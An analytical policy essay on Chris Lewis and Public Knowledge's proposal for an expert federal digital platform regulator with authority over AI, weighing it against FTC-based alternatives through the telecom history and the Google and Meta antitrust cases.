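# Chris Lewis's case for a digital platform regulator with authority over AI

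## Chris Lewis, Public Knowledge and Harold Feld's proposal

Chris Lewis, president and CEO of the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, wants Congress to create an expert federal agency for digital platforms and to give it authority over AI systems. He calls this agency a digital regulator. A digital platform is an online service that connects users with each other or with sellers, advertisers or content, such as a search engine, a social network or a marketplace. Lewis's colleague Harold Feld laid much of the groundwork for the agency in his book *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019).

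Lewis worked for Senator Edward Kennedy and later became deputy director of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) office that handles relations with Congress. He then ran Public Knowledge's lobbying for seven years and has led the group since July 2019, according to Silicon Flatirons' biographical profile, *Chris Lewis*. Axios, in *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C.* (2019), called the group a leading progressive voice on net neutrality, broadband and antitrust. In the fall of 2023, Lewis told a Public Knowledge colleague that the group's job is to counter the voice of industry in policy circles, in an interview for Social Impact Review titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Path Forward for Technology Policy*.

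### Who polices platforms now

No federal agency focuses mainly on digital platforms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce antitrust law by bringing court or agency cases against monopolization and harmful mergers. This enforcement covers nearly every industry and usually starts after a company has acted or announced a merger. The FTC also pursues unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, and by 2019 it had settlements in place with Google and Facebook.

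The FCC, by contrast, is a sector-specific regulator, meaning it is responsible for one industry. It relies heavily on rulemaking, the power to issue binding general rules in advance, under authority from Congress. For example, FCC rules require phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switch carriers, and a customer doesn't have to prove an antitrust violation first. No agency has comparable authority over social networks.

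Feld's case for filling that gap starts with history. Congress passed the food and drug law of 1906 because people worried about the purity of their food. It created a radio commission in 1927 as broadcasting grew powerful, and a securities regulator after the crash of 1929. Companies competed in all of these sectors. Feld therefore argues that Congress may write special rules for platforms when the industry has become central to commerce and daily life and general law handles its problems badly, even if the platforms are not monopolies or public utilities.

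Feld easily shows that platforms are central. American businesses spent roughly $65 billion in 2016 trying to rank higher in search results, and about 68 percent of Americans got some of their news from social media in 2018. These figures don't establish that a regulator would improve platforms, and for that he relies on the record of telephones and cable television.

### The lessons of telephones and cable

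The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local phone monopolies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. This created some of the competition Congress expected, especially in voice service, but the FCC then dropped many of the leasing duties, the incumbents drove out or bought their challengers, and most Americans ended up with no more than two home broadband providers. Feld's more successful example is cable, where a 1992 law required the FCC to develop a common interface between cable systems and televisions and stopped cable companies from withholding programming from rivals. Satellite services became serious competitors, and annual price rises paused until Congress loosened the rules again.

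From this he concludes that rules should target the source of the monopoly, set bright-line limits, and be as self-enforcing as possible. He also wants companies and users to be able to sue on their own, in case the agency becomes reluctant to act or succumbs to agency capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

The history somewhat weakens Feld's case, because the sector consolidated even though the FCC regulated it throughout. By Feld's own account, the FCC delayed television to protect radio, held back cable to protect broadcasters, and later embraced the deregulation he blames for the concentration. His answer is to keep other enforcers alongside the new agency. Antitrust law would stay in force, and so would state law except where the agency could justify overriding it. This is a sensible precaution, but in proposing it Feld concedes that an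 expert agency alone may not be enough.

### What counts as a platform

A service must meet three conditions to fall under Feld's definition. People must access it over the internet. It must have two or more sides, at least one of which is open to the public and lets people sell, publish or interact as well as consume. It must also have powerful network effects, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

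"Powerful" has a mathematical meaning here. The value of a broadcast audience grows roughly in proportion to its size, *N*. If any member can contact any other, value grows roughly as *N*², because the number of possible pairs does too. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 100 people make 4,950. If members can form groups of any size, value grows as 2 to the power *N*, because each new member doubles the number of possible groups. Feld requires one of the last two kinds of growth. YouTube and Amazon qualify, but Netflix does not because its subscribers only watch. Feld also excludes broadband companies, because they provide the internet connection itself. He includes Reddit, though it is much smaller than Facebook, because he wants some consumer protections to apply to platforms of any size.

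He treats these services as a sector because the three features together change how the businesses behave. A platform can add millions of users without building wires to their homes. It can see everything that buyers and sellers do and control what each of them sees. And because one person can be a customer, a reviewer and a seller at once, few individual suppliers are indispensable. Amazon could hold out for months in a 2014 dispute with Hachette, the fourth-largest American book publisher, partly because independent authors could fill the gap.

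### The cost of exclusion

Antitrust analysis usually begins by defining a market and measuring a company's share of it, which works poorly for platforms. When Facebook bought Instagram, one looked like a microblogging site and the other like a photo-sharing app, and regulators found it hard to see them as potential competitors. Feld proposes a supplementary measure he calls the cost of exclusion, which is how much a person or business loses by being shut out of a platform.

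The formula comes from the researchers Rahul Tongia and Ernest Wilson. Take the total value of the network, *V*, and divide it by the number of people who could use it but don't:

**Cost of exclusion = *V* / (*N* − *n*)**

*N* is the number of people who might plausibly join, and *n* is the number who have. Suppose 1,000 people might join a network whose value, in arbitrary units, is the square of its membership.

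| Members | Value per member | Cost per excluded person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 900 | 900 | 8,100 |

When few people belong to a network, those outside it lose little. When half the population belongs, each outsider's loss equals each member's benefit, however the network's value grows with its size, because there are as many outsiders as members. Beyond that point, the outsider's loss increasingly exceeds the member's benefit. Feld would have regulators presume that a platform is dominant once it reaches 50 percent and judge smaller ones case by case, since a small network with unique access to officials or reporters might still have power over people.

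He describes the halfway mark as a "phase shift" after which the cost rises exponentially. The algebra doesn't really support that, because the two quantities cross at one half but neither jumps. Using the formula literally raises bigger problems. Under the group law instead of the pair law, the 500-member network in the table has a value 151 digits long, so the choice of law outweighs everything else. Someone must also decide who counts as a potential user. Feld notes that language, geography, connection speed and the type of service all narrow the figure. Companies would presumably fight over who counts much as they now fight over market definition.

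In *Testimony of Harold Feld* (2019), given to the House Committee on Small Business that November, Feld offered a plainer and more defensible version of the test. A platform is dominant if leaving it would cause a small firm a large drop in revenue or a large new expense, but not if the firm could leave with little loss of business. A regulator could investigate this with sales records. The test also covers unintended harm, as when YouTube changes its payment policy and thousands of video makers lose income.

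Feld uses the cost of exclusion to decide which platforms need closer supervision, and leaves the choice of remedy for later. An exclusion could still be lawful when that cost is high. Even a power company may cut off a customer who never pays.

### Remedies, and the trouble with breakups

Feld offers Congress a set of tools and expects most of the heavier ones to apply only to dominant platforms. Data portability would apply to all platforms. It would let users take their personal data, including their contact lists, to a competing service. Because the contacts never agreed to have their information moved, Feld would notify them, let them delete it, and bar the new service from marketing to them.

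Portability alone doesn't help much if all of a user's friends stay behind. He also turns to interoperability, which lets competing services work together so that a user can leave one and still reach the people on it. The agency could require dominant platforms to open the software interfaces that other programs use to connect to them. He admits that if a whole industry shares one interface, a single security flaw can expose all of it.

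Feld takes other tools almost directly from telephone law. A burglar-alarm company once had to tell the phone company who its customers were to connect them, and the phone company could then use the list to sell its own alarms. The FCC restricted that use. Feld would apply the same principle to a marketplace that learns what independent merchants sell and then launches competing products. He would also stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products. The agency would check compliance through "black box" testing, which compares a system's inputs and outputs without publishing its code.

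He would reverse the usual burden of proof for mergers, with a presumption against a dominant platform buying its way into a neighboring business. The platform could generally still build such a business itself, since that can add competition. Google's Android, for example, gave Apple a competitor in smartphones.

Feld is much more cautious about breaking up companies that are already large. He calls his concern the starfish problem, because some starfish can regrow from torn pieces. Separating Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might create three dominant companies, one each in social networking, photo sharing and messaging. They might compete, but they might also stay out of each other's markets, or one might come to dominate all three again, since the network effects that produced the original giant would remain. Splitting YouTube from Google Search would reduce the data each company holds,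 but each would still lead its own market.

This is a prediction about firms that nobody had yet separated, and Feld acknowledges that the pieces could become rivals. It is a reasonable argument against relying on breakups alone, but a weak one against ever trying them. Feld doesn't use it to rule them out, and he would give the agency explicit power to order them. He advises starting with rules on conduct, which are easier to put in place. This advice is in slight tension with his own lesson from telecommunications, that regulators should address the causes of monopoly rather than try to modify behavior. Portability and interoperability reduce the tension because both weaken the hold that network effects have on users.

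### Which agency, and how much AI

Feld's book insists on continuous oversight by *some* agency, but it advises Congress to write the law first and choose the enforcer afterward. Supporters of a digital regulator sometimes make the book sound more decided than that. Public Knowledge's press release launching it, for example, said that it argues for a new federal agency. Feld considers three options. The FTC knows the companies, but it has no experience with public safety or political disinformation and mostly acts after the fact. The FCC is used to writing rules, but it might favor the physical networks it has always regulated, and online shopping fits its mission poorly. Creating a new agency is "in many ways" the cleanest solution, he writes, with political resistance and expense as the chief barriers. He leans toward a new commission, but the rest of his plan doesn't depend on it. Public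 Knowledge had taken a firmer position by the time of Feld's House testimony six months later, when he told the committee that the organization believed the sector required a specialized agency.

AI plays a smaller part in the 2019 argument. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, mentions it in his foreword, warning that the companies with the most data will have a head start in developing more intelligent algorithms. Feld focuses on the algorithms that rank search results, fill news feeds and recommend products. Users can't easily tell why they see what they see, and he thinks such systems can cause problems that even the platforms don't anticipate. One of his suggestions is a "wobbly algorithm" that deliberately widens the range of results. Another is for the system to treat a user as female instead of male at random intervals, with everything else unchanged, to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

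Lewis brought this framework into the debate over generative AI. He testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on digital competition in March 2023, and Public Knowledge lists that testimony with Feld's book among its materials on the digital regulator. In the interview that fall with Social Impact Review, he kept Feld's idea of an expert agency that studies the industry and writes rules, working alongside antitrust enforcement and existing consumer law. His main addition was to say that the agency would cover digital platforms, "including AI."

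Those words are broader than Feld's definition. An AI system that orders a social network's feed is already part of a platform. It is less clear whether a stand-alone chatbot counts as one. People reach it over the internet, but if it only answers one person at a time, it doesn't connect members of the public with each other, so by Feld's test it looks more like Netflix than YouTube. To cover such chatbots, Congress would have to write a broader definition or give the agency separate authority over AI. Lewis did not say in the interview which he had in mind.

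## Why Lewis wants a separate agency, and why some prefer the FTC

Lewis made his case for a separate agency twice in 2023, first in his Senate testimony of March 7, *Reining in Dominant Platforms* (2023), and again on November 14 at a Brookings Institution panel, *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023). The panel discussed a new book by Mark MacCarthy, a Brookings fellow who worked in Congress during the breakup of AT&T. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, took part too, as did Harleen Gambhir, counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren. Lewis's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

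1. Digital platforms are a distinct sector, and they are powerful enough to need rules of their own.
2. Antitrust enforcement can't restore competition among platforms by itself, and more competition wouldn't cure every harm they do.
3. Competition, privacy and content moderation (a platform's decisions about which posts to allow or promote) affect one another.
4. Congress can't keep technical rules up to date.
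5. Congress should therefore give these problems to one expert agency with rulemaking power, working alongside the antitrust enforcers.

Leibowitz accepts much of this. He told the panel that the country needs new laws on competition, privacy and content moderation, but he would give the work to the FTC. Lewis therefore has to show why the work is needed and also why an existing agency shouldn't do it.

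### Where the sector ends

Lewis told the Senate that platforms have more than economic power, because people also use them to talk to each other, find news and argue about politics. People often can't avoid them even if they want to. He traces this power to network effects, control of the bottlenecks between businesses and their customers, and ownership of many products, related or not.

Ownership is the weakest item on that list. In his own testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hazlett cites a 2005 study and a 2007 survey of the economic literature. Both concluded that when one company owns several stages of production, costs usually fall and consumers benefit. Network effects support Lewis's argument more strongly, since they explain why a better rival might still fail to attract users.

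MacCarthy, Lewis and Feld also draw the sector's boundary differently. MacCarthy would include search, social media, online commerce, mobile apps and advertising technology, but he warned that an agency for everything digital would lose its focus. At Brookings, Lewis could imagine the agency later dealing with video streaming services and promoting diversity and local content there. Feld's definition excludes Netflix. The more kinds of service Lewis includes, the harder it is for him to argue that they share a problem that general law handles badly.

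### What the FCC did for the AT&T breakup

Lewis's main example of regulation and antitrust working together is the breakup of AT&T. The company provided more than 80 percent of the country's phone service through its local companies and long-distance network, and owned the equipment maker Western Electric and the research arm Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued in 1974. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which began operating as seven regional ones in 1984.

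Lewis says the FCC helped widen the range of remedies open to the judge in the AT&T case, and he cites Kramer (2022), *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, a Public Knowledge paper, for the details. The FCC's contribution began in 1968, when it told AT&T to let customers attach their own devices to the telephone network. AT&T then required them to rent a protective box, and the FCC did not prescribe a standard plug that made the box unnecessary for simple equipment until 1975. Other manufacturers were already competing by the time of the settlement, and the FCC's rules for connecting their equipment stayed in force.

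In long distance, the FCC first let companies build private networks for their own use, then let carriers such as MCI sell similar networks to others. By 1982 it was working out how local phone companies should connect the calls of AT&T's rivals. The settlement that broke up AT&T required the local companies to offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. It also used the FCC's distinction between basic phone service and data processing to define which businesses the local companies had to stay out of. One public commenter suggested a detailed, court-supervised injunction instead of a breakup. The court refused, partly because supervising it would have required a vast staff that duplicated the FCC's.

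This is good evidence that a regulator can make a breakup workable, but the FCC's wider record is less favorable. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the government had sued AT&T once before, in 1949, and settled in 1956 without a breakup after the FCC said that AT&T didn't need to give up Western Electric. The FCC later refused to let MCI offer ordinary long-distance service, and an appeals court overruled it in 1977. Kramer acknowledges that the FCC sometimes used caution as a cover for capture. So the FCC supplied much of the technical framework, but a lot of the pressure came from the Justice Department, MCI and the courts.

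When the government sued AT&T in 1974, the FCC had spent more than a decade opening parts of the phone business to competition, and by the settlement it had spent over two. A digital regulator created today would need years to develop a comparable set of rules for a judge to draw on. Kauper (2009), who helped bring the AT&T case, recalls that the government filed it without a complete plan for telecommunications, and he argues that antitrust law stands on its own. Kramer likewise says that enforcers shouldn't wait for a regulator.

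People also disagree about how well the breakup turned out. Local customers paid more and reported less satisfaction with their service. The regional companies began merging in the 1990s, and one of them bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020), which is critical of the breakup, adds that it had no discernible effect on the trend in industry investment. Investment is a narrow measure, since a breakup could lower long-distance prices or widen choice without changing it. The digital rights group EFF concludes that the pieces of a broken-up company will recombine unless the government has a plan for regulated competition afterward. MacCarthy agrees that someone must supervise the pieces, but admits that even a federal judge, the FCC and 50 state commissions didn't make telephone competition work very well.

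### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Lewis's other example is Microsoft, which the government sued in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. He told the panel that by the time enforcement arrived, Google had replaced Microsoft as the "big dog." This is an overstatement, because the final judgment came in 2002, when Google was a four-year-old private company and Windows still ran most personal computers. His broader point about delay is fair, but the example can support other conclusions. New technology may have overtaken a dominant company without help from a regulator. Or the lawsuit may have stopped Microsoft from using Windows to block Google, in which case slow antitrust enforcement did a lot of good.

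The Google search case is a better test, though most of it happened after Lewis spoke. The government sued in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. On September 2, 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that the government had "overreached" in asking for the sale because Google hadn't used Chrome to carry out the illegal conduct (quoted in PPC Land, *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*).

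Mehta's order looks a lot like regulation. According to the Department of Justice, Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini AI app. It must also share some search data with competitors, and supply them with search results and ads while they build their own systems. Lima-Strong reports in *Google Dodges Breakup in Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine* that Mehta also wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from spreading into generative AI. Courts can evidently use antitrust law to try to prevent a company from dominating a new market, at least after it has lost a case over an existing one.

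The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. Enforcers want the court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost reported in *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the monopoly finding thrown out. Both sides asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also still fighting in the trial court over how to carry out the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Lewis can fairly argue that an expert agency would be better equipped than a judge to settle such details.

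A different judge found that Google had also monopolized advertising technology, and in September 2026 she too declined to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both sets of remedies fall far short of the offenses. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

The Meta case is a bigger problem for Lewis's argument. In his testimony he called the government's platform lawsuits, including this one, well grounded in facts and law, but Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on November 18, 2025. Boasberg decided that Meta has no monopoly in social networking because it competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026 and was still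 pursuing it in October. In a reply quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta said that posts by friends now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's.

The market changed while the FTC litigated, which could be read as more evidence of delay. But Lewis also says that platform markets tend to tip toward one company, which makes lasting competition hard to achieve. If TikTok became a serious competitor to Meta without interoperability rules or a breakup, network effects are weaker than he suggests, at least for services built around video from strangers. They may still be strong for services people use to keep in touch with friends, which is the market the FTC says Meta monopolized. The record since 2023 gives more support to Lewis's claim that antitrust cases are slow and rarely end in breakups than to his claim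 that competition won't return without a regulator.

### Moving data that belongs to several people

MacCarthy's best example of competition and privacy conflicting is data portability. Suppose Ana wants to leave a large social network for a small one. If she can take only her own posts, nobody else loses any privacy, but she will have no friends on the new service and will probably go back. If she can also take her contacts, messages and tagged photos, the new service can help her find people she knows, but it will also receive the phone numbers, words and faces of people who never chose to deal with it.

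A competition regulator would lean toward letting Ana take more data, and a privacy regulator toward letting her take less. One compromise is Feld's plan to notify the contacts and let them delete their data. Another is a rule that the new service may use phone numbers to match friends but must then erase the numbers. Each gives up some competition or some privacy. The Google case raised a similar problem. The National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling* warns that handing over all of Google's search data could have exposed people's search histories even after Google removed their names. Mehta ordered Google to share less of it.

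Lewis also links competition to content moderation. With interoperability, users could choose a social network whose moderation they liked, and the government wouldn't have to decide what anyone may say. He called this a "white whale" and admitted that it is technically hard. Kramer illustrates the difficulty with a list of Facebook's features, which had 13 entries under applications and 26 under general features. A regulator would have to decide which of them rivals could connect to.

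These conflicts are real, and they support giving the decisions to one agency. MacCarthy contrasts this with Britain, where separate regulators for competition, privacy and online content must coordinate through a joint forum. But the FTC already handles both antitrust and privacy, so the fact that these issues interact supports Leibowitz's case about as much as Lewis's.

### How fast an agency moves

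Lewis told the Senate that if Congress gets a technical detail wrong, fixing it takes another act of Congress. An agency can study an industry continuously and revise its rules. As an example, Gambhir said at Brookings that a platform law written a few years earlier might have missed many of the questions AI had since raised.

Agencies are not necessarily quick, though. In Lewis's own favorite example, the FCC's rules on data processing took 14 years, by Kramer's count, while the antitrust case against AT&T took a little over seven from filing to settlement. The advantage of rules is more their reach than their speed. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal*, a 2024 question-and-answer sheet, says that a court order applies only to the parties in the case, while an agency can bind every platform at once. The FCC's equipment rules, for example, applied to independent phone companies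 that the AT&T settlement didn't cover.

### Stopping at the FTC

Leibowitz argues that the FTC already has experience with each part of the job. It enforces antitrust law and brings privacy cases, and he regards online disinformation as another form of the deception that the FTC has policed for decades. This last claim is a stretch, because although the FTC can act if a platform misleads users about how it moderates posts, a false political post by an ordinary user is very different from a false advertisement. Leibowitz would also accept piecemeal progress, and thought a privacy law could pass in that Congress. Lewis said he would never turn down a privacy bill, but that the internet won't be healthy until Congress deals with the other problems too.

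MacCarthy would start with the FTC as the regulator and spin off a separate agency later. He doubts that Congress can write new platform rules and build a new agency at the same time, and he notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took years to become fully effective. He expects that the FTC would eventually struggle to be both a law enforcement agency for the whole economy and a specialist regulator for a few industries. If it did both well, he would be content to keep platform regulation there.

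MacCarthy's historical precedent is the telephone. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over phone rates in 1910, and by his account the commission did nothing with it for 20 years. Congress then created the FCC. He tells this story to show that regulation can evolve, but it also shows that, under his plan, an agency with other priorities could neglect platform rules for a generation.

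In its answer sheet, Public Knowledge repeats Feld's objection that the FTC isn't used to acting in advance, and adds that the FTC lacks experience with platforms. It says a new agency would probably be cheaper and more efficient than expanding an old one, but gives no figures. Congress could give the FTC clearer rulemaking power, a larger budget and a platform bureau, so its inexperience is not a decisive objection. The better argument for a separate agency is that its leaders couldn't neglect platforms in favor of other industries the FTC oversees, such as funeral homes and used cars.

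The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leibowitz and MacCarthy prefer the FTC largely because they doubt Congress will create a new agency. Leibowitz said that if he could wave a magic wand and have Warren's proposed agency the next day, he would be all for it. MacCarthy would also skip the FTC stage if the votes existed.

If Congress created a new agency, it would have to decide how to handle overlap with the FTC and the Justice Department. MacCarthy wants one final decision maker. Lewis said he largely agreed, and cited as a warning the government's management of radio spectrum, where the FCC and other agencies had needed a formal agreement on how to work together. But he thinks parallel authority has worked well between the FCC and the antitrust enforcers, because the FCC promotes competition through rules while the enforcers investigate and bring cases. He wants the same division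 of labor for platforms. It would prevent some conflicts, though probably not all. For example, the agency might require a platform to share data in one way while a court in an antitrust case ordered another, and Congress would need to say which requirement prevails.

### Capture

In the usual account of capture, a rule might cost one company billions of dollars and save each member of the public a few, so the company hires lobbyists and experts while most people ignore the rule. Officials come to depend on the industry for information, and sometimes for their next jobs. A single-industry agency may be more vulnerable to capture because it hears from the same few companies every day. Leibowitz told the Brookings panel that he sees more capture in such agencies than in generalist ones like the FTC, but he gave no data for the comparison. The FCC's early treatment of MCI fits his view, although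 the FCC may also have sincerely believed that telephone service was a natural monopoly.

Lewis replied that he isn't afraid of capture because he is more afraid of not having "a cop on the beat" who can act before the harm is done. His reply compares two risks but doesn't show that capture is unlikely. The argument is stronger against people who want no new regulation than against Leibowitz, whose proposal also includes an enforcer. It also assumes that a captured regulator is better than none, which may not be true if the agency writes rules that protect the largest platforms, or if other enforcers stay away because it exists.

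MacCarthy took the danger of capture more seriously, though he called it overstated. He pointed out that nobody proposes abolishing the Food and Drug Administration on the ground that drug companies have captured it. This suggests that people find the agency worth having despite industry influence, but it is little evidence of how much influence there is. His stronger argument is that companies could capture a specialist platform division within the FTC as easily as a separate agency, which Leibowitz had already partly conceded.

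MacCarthy suggests two safeguards. Officials who leave the agency would face tight limits on working for industry on the same issues, and perhaps on any issue before the agency. Commissioners would serve longer terms, maybe ten years, so that they don't treat the post as a step toward a better-paid job. The employment limits may discourage some experts from joining, which is a real drawback because expertise is the main argument for the agency. Long terms are a weaker safeguard now that the Supreme Court has let presidents remove FTC commissioners without cause.

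Leibowitz and Gambhir both favor a backup enforcer. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Leibowitz fought to keep some FTC authority over the same companies, in case a later administration lost interest in consumer protection. Warren's bill would let the FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general enforce alongside the new agency. Public Knowledge also opposes taking power away from existing agencies or the states. Overlapping authority is probably the most useful safeguard, because no one has to predict which agency will fail. But it makes MacCarthy's single final decision maker harder to achieve.

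### Would a new agency slow innovation or protect incumbents?

Critics also worry that a regulator would hold back new services. Tardiff (2021), in *Ex Ante Regulation of Digital Platforms*, finds "cautionary tales" in telecommunications for anyone who wants to write platform rules in advance. MacCarthy answers that regulation used to be the "handmaiden of innovation," a phrase Lewis specifically praised, and that broadcasting, airlines and pharmaceuticals all flourished under it. Airlines are an awkward example because Congress lifted controls on fares and routes in 1978 so that carriers could compete more freely. And by Feld's own account, the FCC delayed both television and cable.

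The history of telephone regulation suggests that a regulator can help or hinder new competitors, depending on the kind of rule it enforces. The FCC let new manufacturers in by making AT&T accept other companies' equipment, but it kept MCI out when MCI needed its permission to sell long-distance service. In his testimony, Lewis asks mostly for rules that open markets, such as interoperability and limits on platforms favoring their own products, and he doesn't propose requiring new platforms to get a license before they open.

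Even helpful rules can favor large companies if compliance costs are mostly fixed. Suppose reports, audits and lawyers cost any platform $5 million a year. That would be 0.005 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion, and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Public Knowledge says the agency would regulate small platforms more lightly to promote competition, but would still protect their users, on the reasonable ground that small companies can cheat people too. The advantage to large companies would then depend largely on how much small ones had to spend to comply with the consumer protection rules.

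## What authority over AI the regulator would have

Lewis described the regulator's work on AI most fully on November 8, 2023, in a statement for one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer and three other senators held to prepare for AI legislation. He wrote that the agency should have authority over "algorithmic decision making, AI systems, and the digital platforms that incorporate them." This list goes beyond Feld's definition of a platform because it names AI systems separately, so it would presumably cover a stand-alone chatbot. But Lewis devoted only one paragraph of the statement to the agency, and most of what he asked for that day didn't require a new agency.

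### Existing law first, then a privacy law

Lewis told Social Impact Review that fall that Public Knowledge doesn't think in terms of "AI policy" alone. He prefers rules for particular uses of AI, such as lending or content ranking, to rules for the models themselves. He advised the senators not to write new AI rules where existing ones are good enough. He supported the April 2023 pledge by the FTC and several other agencies to enforce civil rights, competition and consumer protection law against companies that use AI. He thought courts could apply decades of copyright rulings to AI. He also repeated Public Knowledge's view that Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, doesn't cover what a generative AI system creates.

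Lewis's first request was for a comprehensive privacy law modeled on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a House bill that never became law. The bill contained a good part of the AI regulation he wanted in 2023. It would have let companies use only the personal data they needed, and let people see, correct and delete what companies held about them. It would also have banned algorithmic bias and required companies to audit their systems for it.

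Deleting a customer's data is harder with an AI model than with a database. A company can erase the customer's row from a database, but what a model learned from that customer isn't stored in one place, so the company may have to retrain the model. Lewis's claim that the law would help smaller AI companies compete is also uncertain. He points out that the largest companies collect data from their own users, while start-ups generally get it from intermediaries. A law that restricts data transfers could therefore deprive start-ups of data while the largest companies keep theirs. Lewis himself says that privacy law won't solve every competition problem.

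### Who does what about a biased lending model

Lewis proposed that the regulator help other agencies understand AI systems, support audits, support researchers' access to data, and keep best practices up to date. Where appropriate, it would also create safe harbors, which protect a company from liability if it follows approved steps.

Suppose a bank buys a model trained on past lending decisions to screen loan applications. Among applicants with similar finances, it approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. Federal law already forbids racial discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can investigate. The digital regulator's engineers could help the CFPB find out whether the model was using something like a postal code as a stand-in for race. They could also publish a recommended test for credit models, so that other banks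 can find the problem before they reject anyone. The CFPB would still decide whether to bring a case.

Bennet and Welch's bill, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, would require the regulator to give this help whenever another federal agency asked for it. But the other agency would still have to want to act. If the CFPB ignored the bank, the digital regulator could do little, since an ordinary bank isn't a platform. A safe harbor, meanwhile, might keep protecting a bank after its model's behavior changes. A model that passes an approved test in January may treat applicants differently by June, after the bank retrains it or different people start to apply.

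Lewis said he had no comprehensive proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, but he would generally place it on the companies that develop AI and the platforms that deploy it, because ordinary users can't see inside the systems. Users would still be liable for their own malicious or negligent acts. At the same forum, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argued instead in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"* that liability should fall on the operators who deploy a model and not on its developer, because the developer can't foresee every use.

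Castro's rule works well if the bank chose the training data and set the cutoff for approval, but badly if the developer trained the model on data the bank never saw, because it's hard for the bank to fix problems in a model when it can't examine the data. Lewis's approach handles both situations but gives companies less certainty, because he expects courts to divide responsibility case by case, with guidelines from Congress.

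### Castro's case for waiting

Castro also warned the senators not to rush. He argued that public fear of a new technology rises as critics exaggerate its risks, then fades as most of the predicted harms fail to appear. He thought AI was close to the peak of this cycle. He believed AI raised no fundamentally new privacy problems, so Congress should pass a general privacy law rather than AI-specific privacy rules.

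His own example of data breaches undercuts the argument. He reports nearly 1,800 breaches in the United States in the previous year, affecting hundreds of millions of Americans. People had worried about breaches for two decades, and they kept happening. A history of exaggerated fears is a good reason to ask for evidence, but Congress can't determine from that history which fears are exaggerated.

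Castro and Lewis were closer on privacy than their tone suggests, since both wanted a general privacy law before anything specific to AI. But Castro wanted that law to override state laws and let people opt out of data collection, while Lewis wanted it to limit what companies could collect.

### Licensing models

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a very different agency to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, one that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Bennet and Welch reintroduced their bill two days later, and some coverage linked the two ideas. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Bennet proposes federal commission to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023), for example, opens with Altman's testimony.

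A license is permission to build or release a model. Requiring one might stop a company from releasing a model that could help criminals break into power stations, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a bank was using an approved model to discriminate. Rules on lending are better suited to catching that discrimination than to stopping the release of a dangerous model. None of the five jobs Lewis listed requires a company to get a license.

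At the Brookings panel, MacCarthy objected to having the digital regulator certify foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on, as safe for everyone. If anyone had to do that, he suggested an agency derived from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He called the idea of a general AI agency a "red herring" because AI's harms and benefits come almost entirely from its use. He wanted the CFPB to deal with biased credit systems, the FTC with fraud, and the digital regulator with AI in search, social media and online commerce. Lewis didn't respond before the panel ended.

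His other statements differ on how much authority the regulator would have. In the fall 2023 interview he said that policy should focus on applications, "not bans or restrictions on the technology itself," and a license requirement is a restriction. But in May 2024, Public Knowledge quoted him as wanting a regulator with the authority "to regulate the development of artificial intelligence and other digital platforms." "Development" could mean how companies build models or how the technology changes over time. The most natural reading of the two statements is that he would let the agency audit models but not license them. If Congress copied the 2024 wording into a statute, though, the agency could argue that it had the power to do both.

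In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that falls somewhere between Altman's position and Lewis's. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would license private verifiers to audit those developers, rather than license the models themselves. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office also lists provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, so the draft may resemble what MacCarthy had in mind.

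Even ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which Castro ran when he urged caution in 2023, liked the overall design. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, called it one of the most serious federal attempts so far but wanted changes to the details. The Institute for Law & AI considers it the best federal framework yet for the most advanced systems, and neither assessment depends on a digital platform regulator.

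### Four tests of the bill's definitions

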